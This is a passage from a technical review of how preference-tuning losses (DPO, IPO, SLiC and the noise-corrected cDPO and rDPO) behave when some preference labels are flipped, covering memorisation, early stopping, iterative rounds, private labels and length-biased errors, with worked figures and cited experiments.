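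p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), so that p̃ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2).

With unlimited labels, and a model flexible enough to give every pair its own margin, training minimises p̃f(z) + (1 − p̃)f(−z) for each pair, where z is the margin of A over B. The minimum lies at:

- DPO: z = log(p̃/(1 − p̃))
- IPO: z = p̃ − 1/2
- SLiC: z = 1 if p̃ is above 1/2, and −1 if it is below

For SLiC, the average loss has a constant slope of 1 − 2p̃ when the margin is between −1 and 1. If most labels favour A, the margin therefore rises until it reaches 1. Above 1, the labels for A have no effect, and the labels for B push the margin back down.

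With p = 0.95 and ε = 0.2, p̃ is 0.77. The table shows the resulting margins and, for β = 0.1, how much the odds of A against B grow.

| Loss | Margin, clean labels | Margin, 20% flips | Growth in odds, clean labels | Growth in odds, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.94 | 1.21 | 6 trillion | 180,000 |
| IPO | 0.45 | 0.27 | 90 | 15 |
| SLiC | 1 | 1 | 22,000 | 22,000 |

Label flips at rate ε multiply every IPO margin by 1 − 2ε. Under DPO, they shrink strong preferences the most, because the margin cannot exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), even if careful labellers would be unanimous. At a flip rate of 20%, that limit is 1.39, while the margin for a weak preference with p = 0.6 falls only from 0.41 to 0.24. Flips do not change the margin's sign under any of the three losses as long as ε is below one half, so population risk need not rise.

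This result depends on a flexible model. A simpler model cannot fit every pair independently, and flipped labels can change its best overall fit even with unlimited data. For example, suppose four prompts have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.05, 0.25), (0.05, −0.05) and (0.05, −0.05), and Yes is always right. A linear model trained with DPO on clean labels eventually ranks all four correctly. At a flip rate of 20%, the boundary that minimises the DPO loss gets the last two wrong. Flips do not move IPO's boundary in a linear model, because they multiply the whole solution by 1 − 2ε, but in this example IPO gets the last two prompts wrong even with clean labels.

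### One label per pair

Real datasets usually have a single label for each pair, so the observed share in favour of A is either 0 or 1. A model with enough parameters can fit all these labels, including the flipped ones. DPO's margins then grow without limit, IPO's margins stop at 1/2, and SLiC's gradient vanishes once the margin reaches 1. On a flipped pair, the margin favours the wrong response under all three methods.

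IPO was designed with this problem in mind. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) recounts the argument for it, which is that DPO overfits when preferences are deterministic or nearly so, and neglects the penalty for moving away from the reference model. IPO's finite target limits how large the margin on a memorised error can grow, but it does not prevent the error. DPO does not limit the margin, although its margins grow slowly, with each further unit taking about 2.7 times as long as the one before.

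Memorisation tends to start late because similar pairs first move together. In a group of similar prompts with the same, undisputed right answer and 20% flipped labels, the margin approaches its unlimited-label limit as long as the model gives all the prompts roughly the same margin. That limit is 1.39 for DPO, 0.3 for IPO and 1 for SLiC, and the average training loss there is 0.50, 0.16 and 0.40 respectively. The loss can fall further only if the model starts to separate the flipped pairs from their neighbours. A developer who roughly knows the flip rate can therefore treat a training loss well below these values as a sign of memorisation.

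The delay before a model learns individual exceptions can be long. For a group of 450 prompts with a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.5, a model with fixed embeddings trained with the IPO loss learns the shared answer about 450 times as fast as it learns individual exceptions.

Once the model has fitted most of the correct labels, the flipped ones dominate the gradient. This is clearest for SLiC. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) describes SLiC as almost equivalent to a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss is zero for every example beyond a set margin. After the correctly labelled pairs pass a margin of 1, only the flipped and borderline pairs still change the model.

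The table uses the earlier Gaussian example to illustrate how much worse a model does on new pairs when training continues. It assumes 900 training pairs, 4,096 dimensions and group means four standard deviations from the origin. It compares the boundary after the first gradient step with IPO's final boundary, when a linear model has fitted every label.

| Flip rate | Accuracy after the first step | Accuracy after fitting every label |
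|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 99% | 73% |
| 0.4 | 92% | 62% |

Fitting every label is harmless here if the labels are clean. When 20% of the labels are flipped, it raises the error rate to 15%, although the same noise hardly mattered earlier in training. DPO and SLiC have different final boundaries from IPO, so their figures would differ too. Im and Li could not have seen this effect in their simulations with 2,000 pairs, because a linear model with 512 inputs cannot fit that many randomly flipped labels.

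A single pass over the data largely avoids the problem because each gradient comes from pairs the model has not trained on before. On average, these gradients match the gradient of the loss on unlimited data. Memorising individual labels generally requires training on them repeatedly, and the usual one to three passes involve little repetition.

### A classical guarantee for early stopping

A theorem from outside preference learning covers training up to the point where a network has learned the correct labels but not the wrong ones. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) considers input vectors of length 1 that fall into K clusters of similar size. All inputs in a cluster have the same true label, a number between −1 and 1, and the labels of different classes are at least δ apart. An adversary then changes up to a fraction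 ρ of the labels in each cluster, in any way.

The network has one hidden layer with random initial weights, and gradient descent trains that layer on the squared loss. The theorem requires:

- ρ ≤ δ/8
- clusters whose radius is small compared with how distinct their centres are
- a number of hidden units that grows with K but not with the number of examples

With high probability, the network learns to label every input near a cluster centre correctly, including the training inputs whose labels were wrong. This takes at most on the order of K steps, up to factors that depend on how distinct the centres are.

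For two classes labelled −1 and 1, δ is 2 and the theorem allows up to 25% wrong labels in each cluster. The limit applies to each cluster separately, so random flips at a rate of 20% can exceed it. With 100 examples per cluster, about 9% of clusters would have more than 25% wrong labels by chance.

The proof splits the gap between the labels and the network's outputs into a clean part and a part due to corruption. Within a cluster, a small change in the weights moves all the outputs in nearly the same way, so gradient descent quickly learns what the members of a cluster have in common and only slowly learns the differences between them, where most of the corruption lies. Li and colleagues also prove that fitting different labels to two inputs a distance ε₀ apart requires the weights to move by an amount of order δ/ε₀, so tighter clusters make memorisation harder.

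The experiments show the same two stages. A network with 4.8 million parameters, trained on handwritten digits with half the labels corrupted, recovered nearly all the true training labels when training stopped early. After 200 passes it had fitted the corrupted labels, and its accuracy on new digits had dropped.

Several things would have to change before this theorem could cover preference tuning:

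- **The loss.** IPO is already a squared loss with targets of 1/2 and −1/2. For DPO, a proof would have to control how the weights of the pairs change as the margins grow. For SLiC, it would have to handle the corner at 1.
- **The starting point.** Preference tuning starts from a trained language model, so the proof would need evidence that small changes to this model also move similar pairs together.
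- **The clusters.** For long responses, pairs would have to cluster by how their margins respond to changes in the weights, with the same response position correct throughout a cluster.

The last condition looks hard to meet even for the persona data. The theorem requires the centres of different classes to be at least two cluster radii apart. When Llama-3.1-8B embeddings are scaled to length 1, a typical embedding lies about 0.30 from its group's mean, but the two means appear to be only about 0.14 apart. Smaller clusters within each persona might satisfy the condition, but nobody has shown that they exist. The theorem also gives the stopping time only up to unknown constants, so a developer would still need another way to choose it.

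### When to stop

Few studies have directly measured when language models fit deliberately flipped preference pairs. The closest evidence concerns the order in which models learn ordinary pairs. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) took 300 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback and recorded the step after which each pair's margin stayed above 0.4. They did 40 runs, training each of four models on ten subsets of the training data. The models learned the pairs in a similar order across runs, so some pairs are consistently hard. Training on the hard pairs lowered the win rate, and leaving them out helped more than showing them last.

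Gao and colleagues argue that wrong labels are not the main cause of this result, although they would explain it. When they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, performance still fell. This test is weak because if 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70% wrong. It also used a dataset they describe as high-quality, and hard pairs did more harm on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain wrong labels. Better evidence for their view is that larger models benefited from more of the hard pairs. The best share of the data to use rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion.

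Methods that use margins to find wrong labels, such as the one by Cho and colleagues, depend on when the margins are measured. Once a model has memorised a flipped pair, the pair's margin agrees with the wrong label, so the method misses the error. Margins also grow during training, so a fixed cut-off flags more and more pairs, as *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* points out. Its method and the one by Cho and colleagues therefore both rescale the margins.

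In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback for several passes. DPO's win rate against the initial model rose in the first few passes and then dropped considerably. The checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs, which is where developers often stop, had a lower win rate than a checkpoint with a higher loss. The researchers did not flip any labels, so the result does not show that wrong labels caused the decline.

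Flipped labels would make the rule worse, because the held-out pairs contain them too. Suppose a model ranks every held-out pair correctly, always with the same margin, and 20% of the labels are wrong. Its DPO evaluation loss is 0.50 at a margin of 1.39 but 0.82 at a margin of 4, which is higher than the 0.69 of an untrained model. The rising loss would look like overfitting although the model makes no errors. Held-out accuracy is more reliable. Uniform flips at rate ε turn a true accuracy a into an observed accuracy of ε + (1 − 2ε)a, so the best checkpoint stays the best on average. But a difference of one percentage point shrinks to 0.6 points, so developers need more held-out pairs to detect it.

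A small set of checked labels would help with both measures. For a different purpose, *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) built sets of 256 summary pairs and 512 dialogue pairs, and reversed a label when three language models all judged it wrong.

Even with clean labels, loss is not a reliable guide to win rate. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, point out that an update can improve the ranking of the pairs in the dataset while making bad responses outside the dataset more probable. They recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps, similarly chose its DPO checkpoints by accuracy on development tasks. It reports three fine-tuning runs in which evaluation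 loss was lowest near step 600. Task accuracy also peaked there in one run, but in the other two it was highest at the final checkpoint, step 1,396.

When such tests take too many resources, a fall in the probability of the preferred responses can be a warning sign. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations and found that a rise in this probability during training was a better guide to the right checkpoint than the margin or the accuracy. The margin can grow while both responses become less probable, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls faster.

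Barla and colleagues propose a method that depends less on the stopping point. They train several copies of the model on separate parts of the data, and give each response a probability based on the lowest value among the copies, after an adjustment for each prompt. With enough copies, the win rate rose and then levelled off. In principle, the method should also partly protect against memorised flips. Each flipped pair appears in only one part of the data, so only one copy can memorise it. Because the method uses the lowest value, that copy cannot make a bad response likely on its own, though it can still make a good response unlikely.

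### Errors over repeated rounds of DPO

In iterative DPO, the model from one round writes the responses for the next and usually becomes the new reference model. All margins then restart at zero, because the new reference already includes the changes from earlier rounds. IPO's limit of 1/2 therefore applies to each round separately. Over three rounds, the margin relative to the original model could reach 1.5. At β = 0.1, the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one would then have grown about 3 million-fold.

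Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested three rounds of training with different flip rates. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 12,000 helpfulness examples, with one pass per round. After each round, a reward model ranked the new responses, and Fu and Xue flipped a random share of the labels. The table gives win rates against the model before preference training, as judged by a small OpenAI model.

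| Flip rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 0.1 | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 0.3 | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 0.5 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 0.7 | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

With clean labels the model improved in every round, but at flip rates of 10% and 30% it peaked in the second round. Each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the declines of about two points in this table are weak evidence on their own. Other measures fell further at a 10% flip rate. The win rate on UltraFeedback prompts, for example, dropped from 57.4% to 51.1% between the second and third rounds.

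Fu and Xue attribute the decline to errors that pass from one reference model to the next. When they used a weighted average of the models from all earlier rounds as the reference, the win rate at a 10% flip rate rose to 68.4% in the third round. But fresh random flips should partly cancel over the rounds, because each new set of labels still favours the better response on average. The experiment covers one model and does not separate inherited errors from other effects of long training.

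Errors that recur in every round are more dangerous, because later labels do not correct them. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied such errors by having small language models supervise larger ones on mathematics, coding and instruction-following. The small models supplied both the example answers for the initial fine-tuning and the comparisons for DPO. Several rounds of DPO then improved the larger models little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. On the mathematics problems, DPO did improve the same starting model when the comparisons were always correct.

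Ye and colleagues found that training on unreliable comparisons required a large β to prevent a decline, but the large β also kept the model from unlearning the mistakes in its example answers. They had more success using the comparisons to replace poor example answers, then retraining from the original pretrained model in each round. Each round therefore discards the previous model's weights, although mistakes can remain in the examples. The method also worked better than DPO when the comparisons came from people who had at most a minute for each one.

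A model that labels its own responses is especially likely to repeat its errors. *CREAM* (2024) warns that treating such labels as certain can produce overconfident mistakes and pass them on. Its method gives less weight to pairs that different models rank differently.

Drawing more responses per prompt can also add wrong labels when an imperfect automatic checker decides which responses are correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) calls this false positive amplification. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, and the checker wrongly accepts 2% of incorrect answers. The chance that at least one incorrect answer passes is 8% with four attempts and 73% with 64. The wrong labels accumulate on the hardest problems, where the model has few correct answers to offset them.

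## Losses corrected for a known flip rate

Developers who know how often labels are reversed can correct the loss for it. Standard training software offers two such versions of DPO, conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO). They change the loss in opposite ways, but the initial gradient of each points in the same direction as DPO's.

### Two corrections and a proof

Let z be the margin in favour of the response that the label prefers, and let ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) be the DPO loss. If labels flip at rate ε, a model with margin z gives the observed label a probability of (1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z). The negative logarithm of this probability is the exact loss for noisy labels. Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO as a simpler upper bound on it:

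cDPO: (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z).

Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, proposed cDPO in 2023. This loss uses label smoothing, which treats every label as correct with probability 1 − ε. According to the documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's library for preference training, developers can switch to cDPO by setting `label_smoothing` to a value between 0 and 0.5.

Chowdhury and colleagues' own loss, rDPO, subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

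rDPO: [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

Since ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, both losses are the DPO loss plus a straight line:

- cDPO: ℓ(z) + εz
- rDPO: ℓ(z) − cz, where c = ε/(1 − 2ε)

So cDPO discourages large margins and rDPO encourages them.

The rDPO loss is unbiased, which means that its average over the random flips equals the DPO loss on the correct label. To prove this, let z now be the margin in favour of the truly better response:

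1. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct and the loss is ℓ(z) − cz.
2. With probability ε the label is flipped and the loss is ℓ(−z) + cz, which equals ℓ(z) + z + cz.
3. The average is ℓ(z) + εz − (1 − 2ε)cz. Since (1 − 2ε)c = ε, the last two terms cancel and leave ℓ(z).

The same calculation for cDPO gives ℓ(z) + 2ε(1 − ε)z. This is the average DPO loss when labels flip at a rate of 2ε(1 − ε), so cDPO is equivalent on average to DPO with the noise applied to the labels twice. A flip rate of 20% has the effect of 32%, and 40% has the effect of 48%.

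On the earlier pair, careful labellers prefer A 95% of the time and 20% of labels then flip. With unlimited labels, DPO's margin settles at 1.21, cDPO's at 0.67 and rDPO's at 2.94, the value for clean labels. All three rank the pair correctly, but with a less flexible model, rDPO can improve the ranking too. In the earlier example of a linear model and four prompts, DPO and cDPO each get two prompts wrong at a 20% flip rate, while rDPO eventually ranks all four correctly.

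Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the same formula corrects other losses. For IPO, it only moves the target margin from 1/2 to 1/(2(1 − 2ε)), which is equivalent to training ordinary IPO with β multiplied by 1 − 2ε. For SLiC, it makes the loss non-convex, and even without the correction, SLiC's margin with unlimited labels is the same with and without flips.

### Gradient weights

The DPO gradient weights each pair by σ(−z). The linear term in the loss lowers this weight by ε under cDPO and raises it by c under rDPO. The table gives the weights for ε = 0.2. When a weight is negative, the gradient step pushes the pair's margin back down.

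| Margin in favour of the label | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |

At zero margin, cDPO's weights are DPO's multiplied by 1 − 2ε, and rDPO's are DPO's multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ε). As with every GPO loss, the first step has the same direction as DPO's and differs only in length, so early in training a correction acts like a change of learning rate. At a flip rate of 40%, rDPO's first step is the one DPO would take with five times the learning rate. Under AdamW, the first steps also have the same length.

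Im and Li leave noise-robust versions of DPO to future work, but their theorem covers both cDPO and rDPO. It requires a loss that slopes downwards at zero and has bounded curvature, and the straight line that each method adds to the DPO loss leaves the curvature unchanged. The permitted flip rates, the time limit and the bound on the risk are the same as for DPO. Im and Li advise using a noise-aware loss when the data are poorly separated, but cDPO and rDPO can improve the ranking only later in training.

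Once the model has begun to memorise a flipped label, the losses have very different effects. Suppose the flip rate is 0.2 and the margin in favour of the wrong response has reached 3. DPO now barely increases the margin. cDPO reduces it towards 1.39, which limits how strongly the model can fit any single label, right or wrong. rDPO keeps increasing it, with a weight that never falls below 1/3. rDPO's correction works on average over many pairs, but it makes the error on each flipped pair worse.

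The correction also adds variance. For a given margin z, the random label gives the rDPO loss a standard deviation of |z|√(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε). At a flip rate ε of 40% and a margin of 3, this is about 7.3, while the clean loss being estimated is only 0.05. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that the variance stays bounded, but they show this for the loss before division by 1 − 2ε, so their bound leaves out the growth in variance as ε approaches one half.

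### The guarantee for rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues prove how close rDPO comes to the optimal policy. They consider policies in which π_θ(y|x) is proportional to exp(f_θ(x, y)), with d parameters θ. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- Before the flips, labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the flip rate is known.
- Some θ* in the class gives the optimal policy.
- The parameter vector has a length of at most B.
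- f is bounded, its gradient has a length of at most α₁, and its second derivatives are at most α₂.

Let θ̂ minimise the rDPO loss on n pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ [C/(mβ(1 − 2ε))] · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) + C′B · √(λ + α₂/(mβ(1 − 2ε)) + α₁α₂B).

C and C′ are constants, and m is the smallest slope of σ over the range of margins that the class allows. The distance on the left gives more weight to directions in which the two responses of a training pair tend to differ, and the small constant λ adds some weight to every direction.

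The first term is of order (1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n), so it vanishes as n grows. The second term vanishes only for log-linear policies, where f is linear in θ and α₂ is zero. For a neural network, α₂ is positive, so this term remains however many pairs there are. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, mβ(1 − 2ε) is at most 0.015, so the bound multiplies α₂ by at least 67 before taking the square root. The bound therefore gives little information about fine-tuning a whole language model.

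The number of pairs needed for a given error is proportional to 1/m², and m also depends on the range of margins the class allows. Raising the largest allowed margin from 3 to 6 lowers m from about 0.045 to about 0.0025, which alone increases the number of pairs needed more than 300-fold.

For log-linear policies, a second theorem uses the error in the parameters to bound the loss of reward. It makes a coverage assumption that the reference model's responses vary in every direction of the feature space, because otherwise the training pairs might contain no information about a direction that affects the reward. Let κ be the largest ratio of the features' variance under any policy in the class to their variance under the reference model. The trained policy's average reward then falls short of the optimal policy's by at most the highest possible reward times √(κ/2) times the distance above.

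When the training pairs themselves cover every direction, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many noisy pairs as DPO needs clean ones. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%. *ROPO* (2024) gives these rates as the two ends of the range found in earlier studies of human and AI labels. A dataset of 260,000 pairs, the largest in Olmo 3's preference stage, would be equivalent to about 94,000 clean pairs at 20% and 10,400 at 40%. The same factor appeared earlier for the first gradient step of the uncorrected losses, so it comes from the noise, and rDPO doesn't remove it.

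This guarantee, from Chowdhury and colleagues, bounds the reward of the policy's responses once training has fully minimised the rDPO loss. Im and Li's finite-step theorem instead bounds how often a model misranks new pairs after a short period of training with any GPO loss. Reward depends on the size of the margins as well as their sign. In the example with 95% agreement and β = 0.1, training raises the odds of the better response about 830-fold under cDPO, 180,000-fold under DPO and 6 trillion-fold under rDPO. If the better response started out a million times less probable than the other under the reference model, only rDPO would make it the more probable one.

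### A loss with no lower limit

As the margin z grows, ℓ(z) approaches zero and the rDPO loss approaches −cz, which falls without limit. At ε = 0.2 and a margin of 10, the loss is about −3.3. The average over all possible flips can't fall below zero, because it equals the clean DPO loss. But a training set contains only one draw of the labels, and a model that can fit every label can lower its training loss indefinitely by increasing all the margins, including those of the flipped pairs.

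A model that can't tell the flipped pairs apart may have the same problem. Suppose a group of similar prompts shares one margin z, and a share q of their labels is wrong. The average rDPO loss is then

ℓ(z) + [(q − ε)/(1 − 2ε)] · z.

If q is below ε, the second term is negative and the loss has no minimum. Even when ε is exactly right, q falls below ε by chance in about half of such groups.

The theorem avoids the difficulty by limiting the length of θ to B. Developers don't normally impose such a limit on a language model, so the learning rate and the number of steps have to keep θ from growing too long. Stopping training in time therefore matters more with rDPO than with DPO.

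The exact loss for noisy labels does not have this defect. At a 20% flip rate it always lies between 0.22 and 1.61. With unlimited labels its minimum is at the clean margin of 2.94, despite the bias for which Chowdhury and colleagues set it aside. But its gradient almost vanishes when the model's margin is large and in the opposite direction to the label, so a model that starts out badly wrong about a pair learns slowly from correct labels.

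All of this assumes that developers know ε. If they use a different rate e, then with unlimited labels rDPO's margin z settles where σ(z) = (p̃ − e)/(1 − 2e). Here p̃ is the share of observed labels that favour A. The table continues the example, in which the true flip rate is 20% and p̃ is 0.77.

| Assumed flip rate | rDPO margin | cDPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 0.10 | 1.64 | 0.92 |
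| 0.20 | 2.94 | 0.67 |
| 0.22 | 4.01 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | no limit | 0.55 |

If the assumed flip rate is too low, rDPO gives a margin between DPO's and the correct one. Overestimating the rate is more dangerous, since an error of three percentage points leaves the rDPO loss with no minimum. Under cDPO, a larger assumed rate only shrinks the margin further, and its sign stays correct in every row.

ε is easy to overestimate, because the share of wrong labels in a dataset includes those due to ordinary Bradley-Terry randomness, and rDPO should correct only for flips on top of that. This randomness alone could account for an error rate of 25%. A developer who then set ε to 0.25 would be correcting for flips that never happened, and the loss would have no finite optimum for any pair on which more than 75% of labels would agree. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning ε by cross-validation.

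### The 2024 experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. Each prompt was the first 20 tokens of an IMDb review. The model wrote four continuations per prompt, which gives six pairs, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, between 0 and 1. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, flipped labels at a rate of 40% and trained on 10,000 pairs. The table shows the average reward of new reviews. Its last column, calculated separately, shows the margin at which each loss would settle with unlimited labels, given that the labels were certain before the flips.

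| Loss | 200 steps | 400 steps | 600 steps | 800 steps | 1,000 steps | Margin limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | none |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | none |

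rDPO matched training on clean labels throughout. The reported spread suggests that nearly every review scored close to 0 or 1, so DPO's final 0.88 means that about 12% of its reviews were negative.

The final scores closely follow the margin limits. cDPO and IPO, which allow the smallest margins, did worst, and SLiC did slightly better than DPO. At β = 0.1, a limit of 0.08 lets the odds of the better response rise to only slightly more than double. The experiment may therefore have mainly measured how far each loss lets the model move from the reference model. A smaller β would let the model move further under the other losses too, and might have closed part of the gap. Memorised flips are a less likely explanation, because rDPO was already ahead after 200 steps, when training with batches of 16 had covered only a third of the data.

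The test also favoured rDPO in other ways. The researchers had added the flips themselves, so they knew the rate. The classifier rewards only positive sentiment, so it doesn't penalise a model that has drifted far from normal reviews. DPO dropped to 0.72 at step 400 and then recovered, which suggests that results could vary considerably between training runs.

In the same setting, the researchers trained separate reward models on the noisy labels and used them for reinforcement learning. The final reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased correction. Label smoothing helped here, although it hurt in DPO, and the margin limits don't explain why.

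The second experiment used Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations without added noise. The researchers tried flip rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for rDPO, found 0.1 best on part of the test set, and used the same value for cDPO. They then measured how much each method improved the model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses:

| Model | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
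| Llama-2-7B | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

The order is the same for both models, even though different AI judges compared the responses. rDPO's lead over DPO is modest, and rDPO had a tuned parameter that DPO lacks. The best value of that parameter, 0.1, is well below the 25–30% of labels that other researchers consider wrong in these data, which is expected if much of what they count as error is Bradley-Terry randomness. In a 2026 comparison described in the next section, rDPO recovered part of the performance lost to noise, while cDPO recovered none.

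### Labels that are both private and corrupted

Developers know the flip rate exactly when they flip labels themselves to protect privacy. A preference can reveal something personal, such as a person's attitude to financial risk. Under randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, a random device reverses each label with probability 1/(e^b + 1) before anyone else sees it. A change in the person's true preference then changes the probability of any reported label by a factor of at most e^b. The number b is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives more privacy.

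| Privacy budget b | Flip rate | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 4.7 times |
| 0.5 | 38% | 17 times |
| 0.1 | 48% | 400 times |

*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) notes that randomised response already attains the lower bound that applies to every method with the same local privacy guarantee. A different way of hiding the labels would therefore not do much better.

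*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) analyses rDPO on such labels for log-linear policies and sharpens the 2024 bound by Chowdhury and colleagues on the lost reward. In the general case, the 2024 bound contains a term that shrinks only like n^(−1/4), because its proof requires a λ of order √(d/n) and the error includes B√λ. Zhou and colleagues need a λ of only about d/n, so their whole bound shrinks like n^(−1/2), and halving the error takes 4 times as many pairs instead of 16. Their guarantee still requires the data to cover every policy in the class, whereas their guarantee for RLHF with a cautious reward estimate requires coverage only of the comparison policy.

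Zhou and colleagues then add an adversary who inspects the data and chooses the values of up to a fraction α of the labels. More data can't remove the resulting error. The bound contains a term of order √α if the corruption comes before the random flips, and √α/(1 − 2ε) if it comes after. The second term is larger because rDPO multiplies every label's influence by 1/(1 − 2ε) to compensate for the flips. For a label corrupted beforehand, this only restores the influence lost to the flips, but a label corrupted afterwards has lost none and is still magnified. With α = 1% and b = 0.5, the two terms are 0.1 and 0.41, before constants. They suspect that a better analysis could reduce this gap in the general case.

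They tested both results on 1,697 synthetic pairs about financial decisions, in which the preferred response was always the low-risk option. They trained GPT-2 Large and had a Llama 3 model compare its responses with those of the model before preference training. With b = 0.5, the win rate was 65.8% for rDPO and 60.4% for DPO, and with b = 0.1 it was 59.0% and 55.4%. The standard deviations across five runs were as high as 5.6 points, so these differences are only suggestive. They ran rDPO through the TRL library, where the label_smoothing parameter also sets rDPO's flip rate. The same setting can therefore raise or lower every pair's weight, depending on the loss type.

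The order of corruption and flipping had a clearer effect. With b = 0.5 and α = 10%, rDPO's win rate was 64.4% when the corruption came before the flips and 58.6% when it came after, with standard deviations below 3 points. The corruption in this test made a random tenth of the labels wrong. If it comes first, the later flips correct some of those labels and 40% of all labels end up wrong. If it comes second, 44% do. Because both rates are near one half, this difference reduces the remaining signal, 1 − 2ε, considerably, from 0.20 to 0.12.

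*SquareχPO* (2025) studies the same two orders with a different training objective and extends the privacy guarantee from the labels to the prompts and responses.

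## Errors that depend on the pair, and the limits of detecting them

Corrected losses such as cDPO and rDPO assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. But labellers' mistakes can follow a pattern, for example when they favour the longer response even if it is worse. Such a pattern can rotate the decision boundary away from the correct one, and more data with the same pattern will not correct this.

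### Uneven flip rates and their average

Im and Li prove their theorem for a single flip rate. They remark that it would also apply if each pair had its own rate and ε were the average, because Hoeffding's inequality would still bound the number of wrong labels. But the boundary also depends on which pairs have the wrong labels.

Let x be a pair's embedding, ε(x) its flip rate and ℓ* its correct label, which is +1 or −1. The pair's average contribution to the first gradient step is proportional to (1 − 2ε(x))ℓ*x. Over the whole dataset, this averages to

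(1 − 2ε̄) · E[ℓ*x] − 2 · Cov(ε(x), ℓ*x),

where ε̄ is the average flip rate. If flip rates have nothing to do with the embeddings, the covariance is zero and the remark is correct. Otherwise, the covariance adds a component that can point in any direction.

Suppose a model compares responses A and B using two features. Quality is +1 if A is better and −1 if B is better. Length is +1 if A is longer and −1 if B is longer. All four combinations are equally common. Labellers always choose correctly when the better response is longer, but they choose the wrong response 60% of the time when it is shorter, so the overall flip rate is 30%. The table shows the weight that the first gradient step gives to each feature, and the resulting margin in favour of the better response, up to a constant factor.

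| Labels | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Margin if the better response is longer | Margin if it is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 30% flipped at random | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 30% flipped through length bias | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.2 |

Random flips leave every margin positive, but with length bias the model misranks every pair in which quality and length conflict, which is half of all pairs. More data makes this outcome more certain. The chance that the sample happens to produce the right boundary is about 7% with 100 pairs and about three in a million with 1,000.

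Longer training doesn't help either. On a conflicting pair, where 60% of labels favour the longer response, DPO's margin for the better response converges to log(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, even with unlimited labels. The rDPO loss of Chowdhury and colleagues increases the error. At an assumed flip rate of 30%, it adjusts the 60% majority up to 75% to compensate for the assumed noise, and the margin converges to −1.10.

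Most labels on conflicting pairs are wrong in this example, but a minority of wrong labels can also make the first step go wrong if the length feature is larger. Suppose the feature takes the values ±2 and labellers get a quarter of the conflicting pairs wrong, so the overall flip rate is 12.5%. The first boundary again misclassifies every conflicting pair. Longer training does help here, because three quarters of the labels on those pairs are right and the model can fit both kinds of pair.

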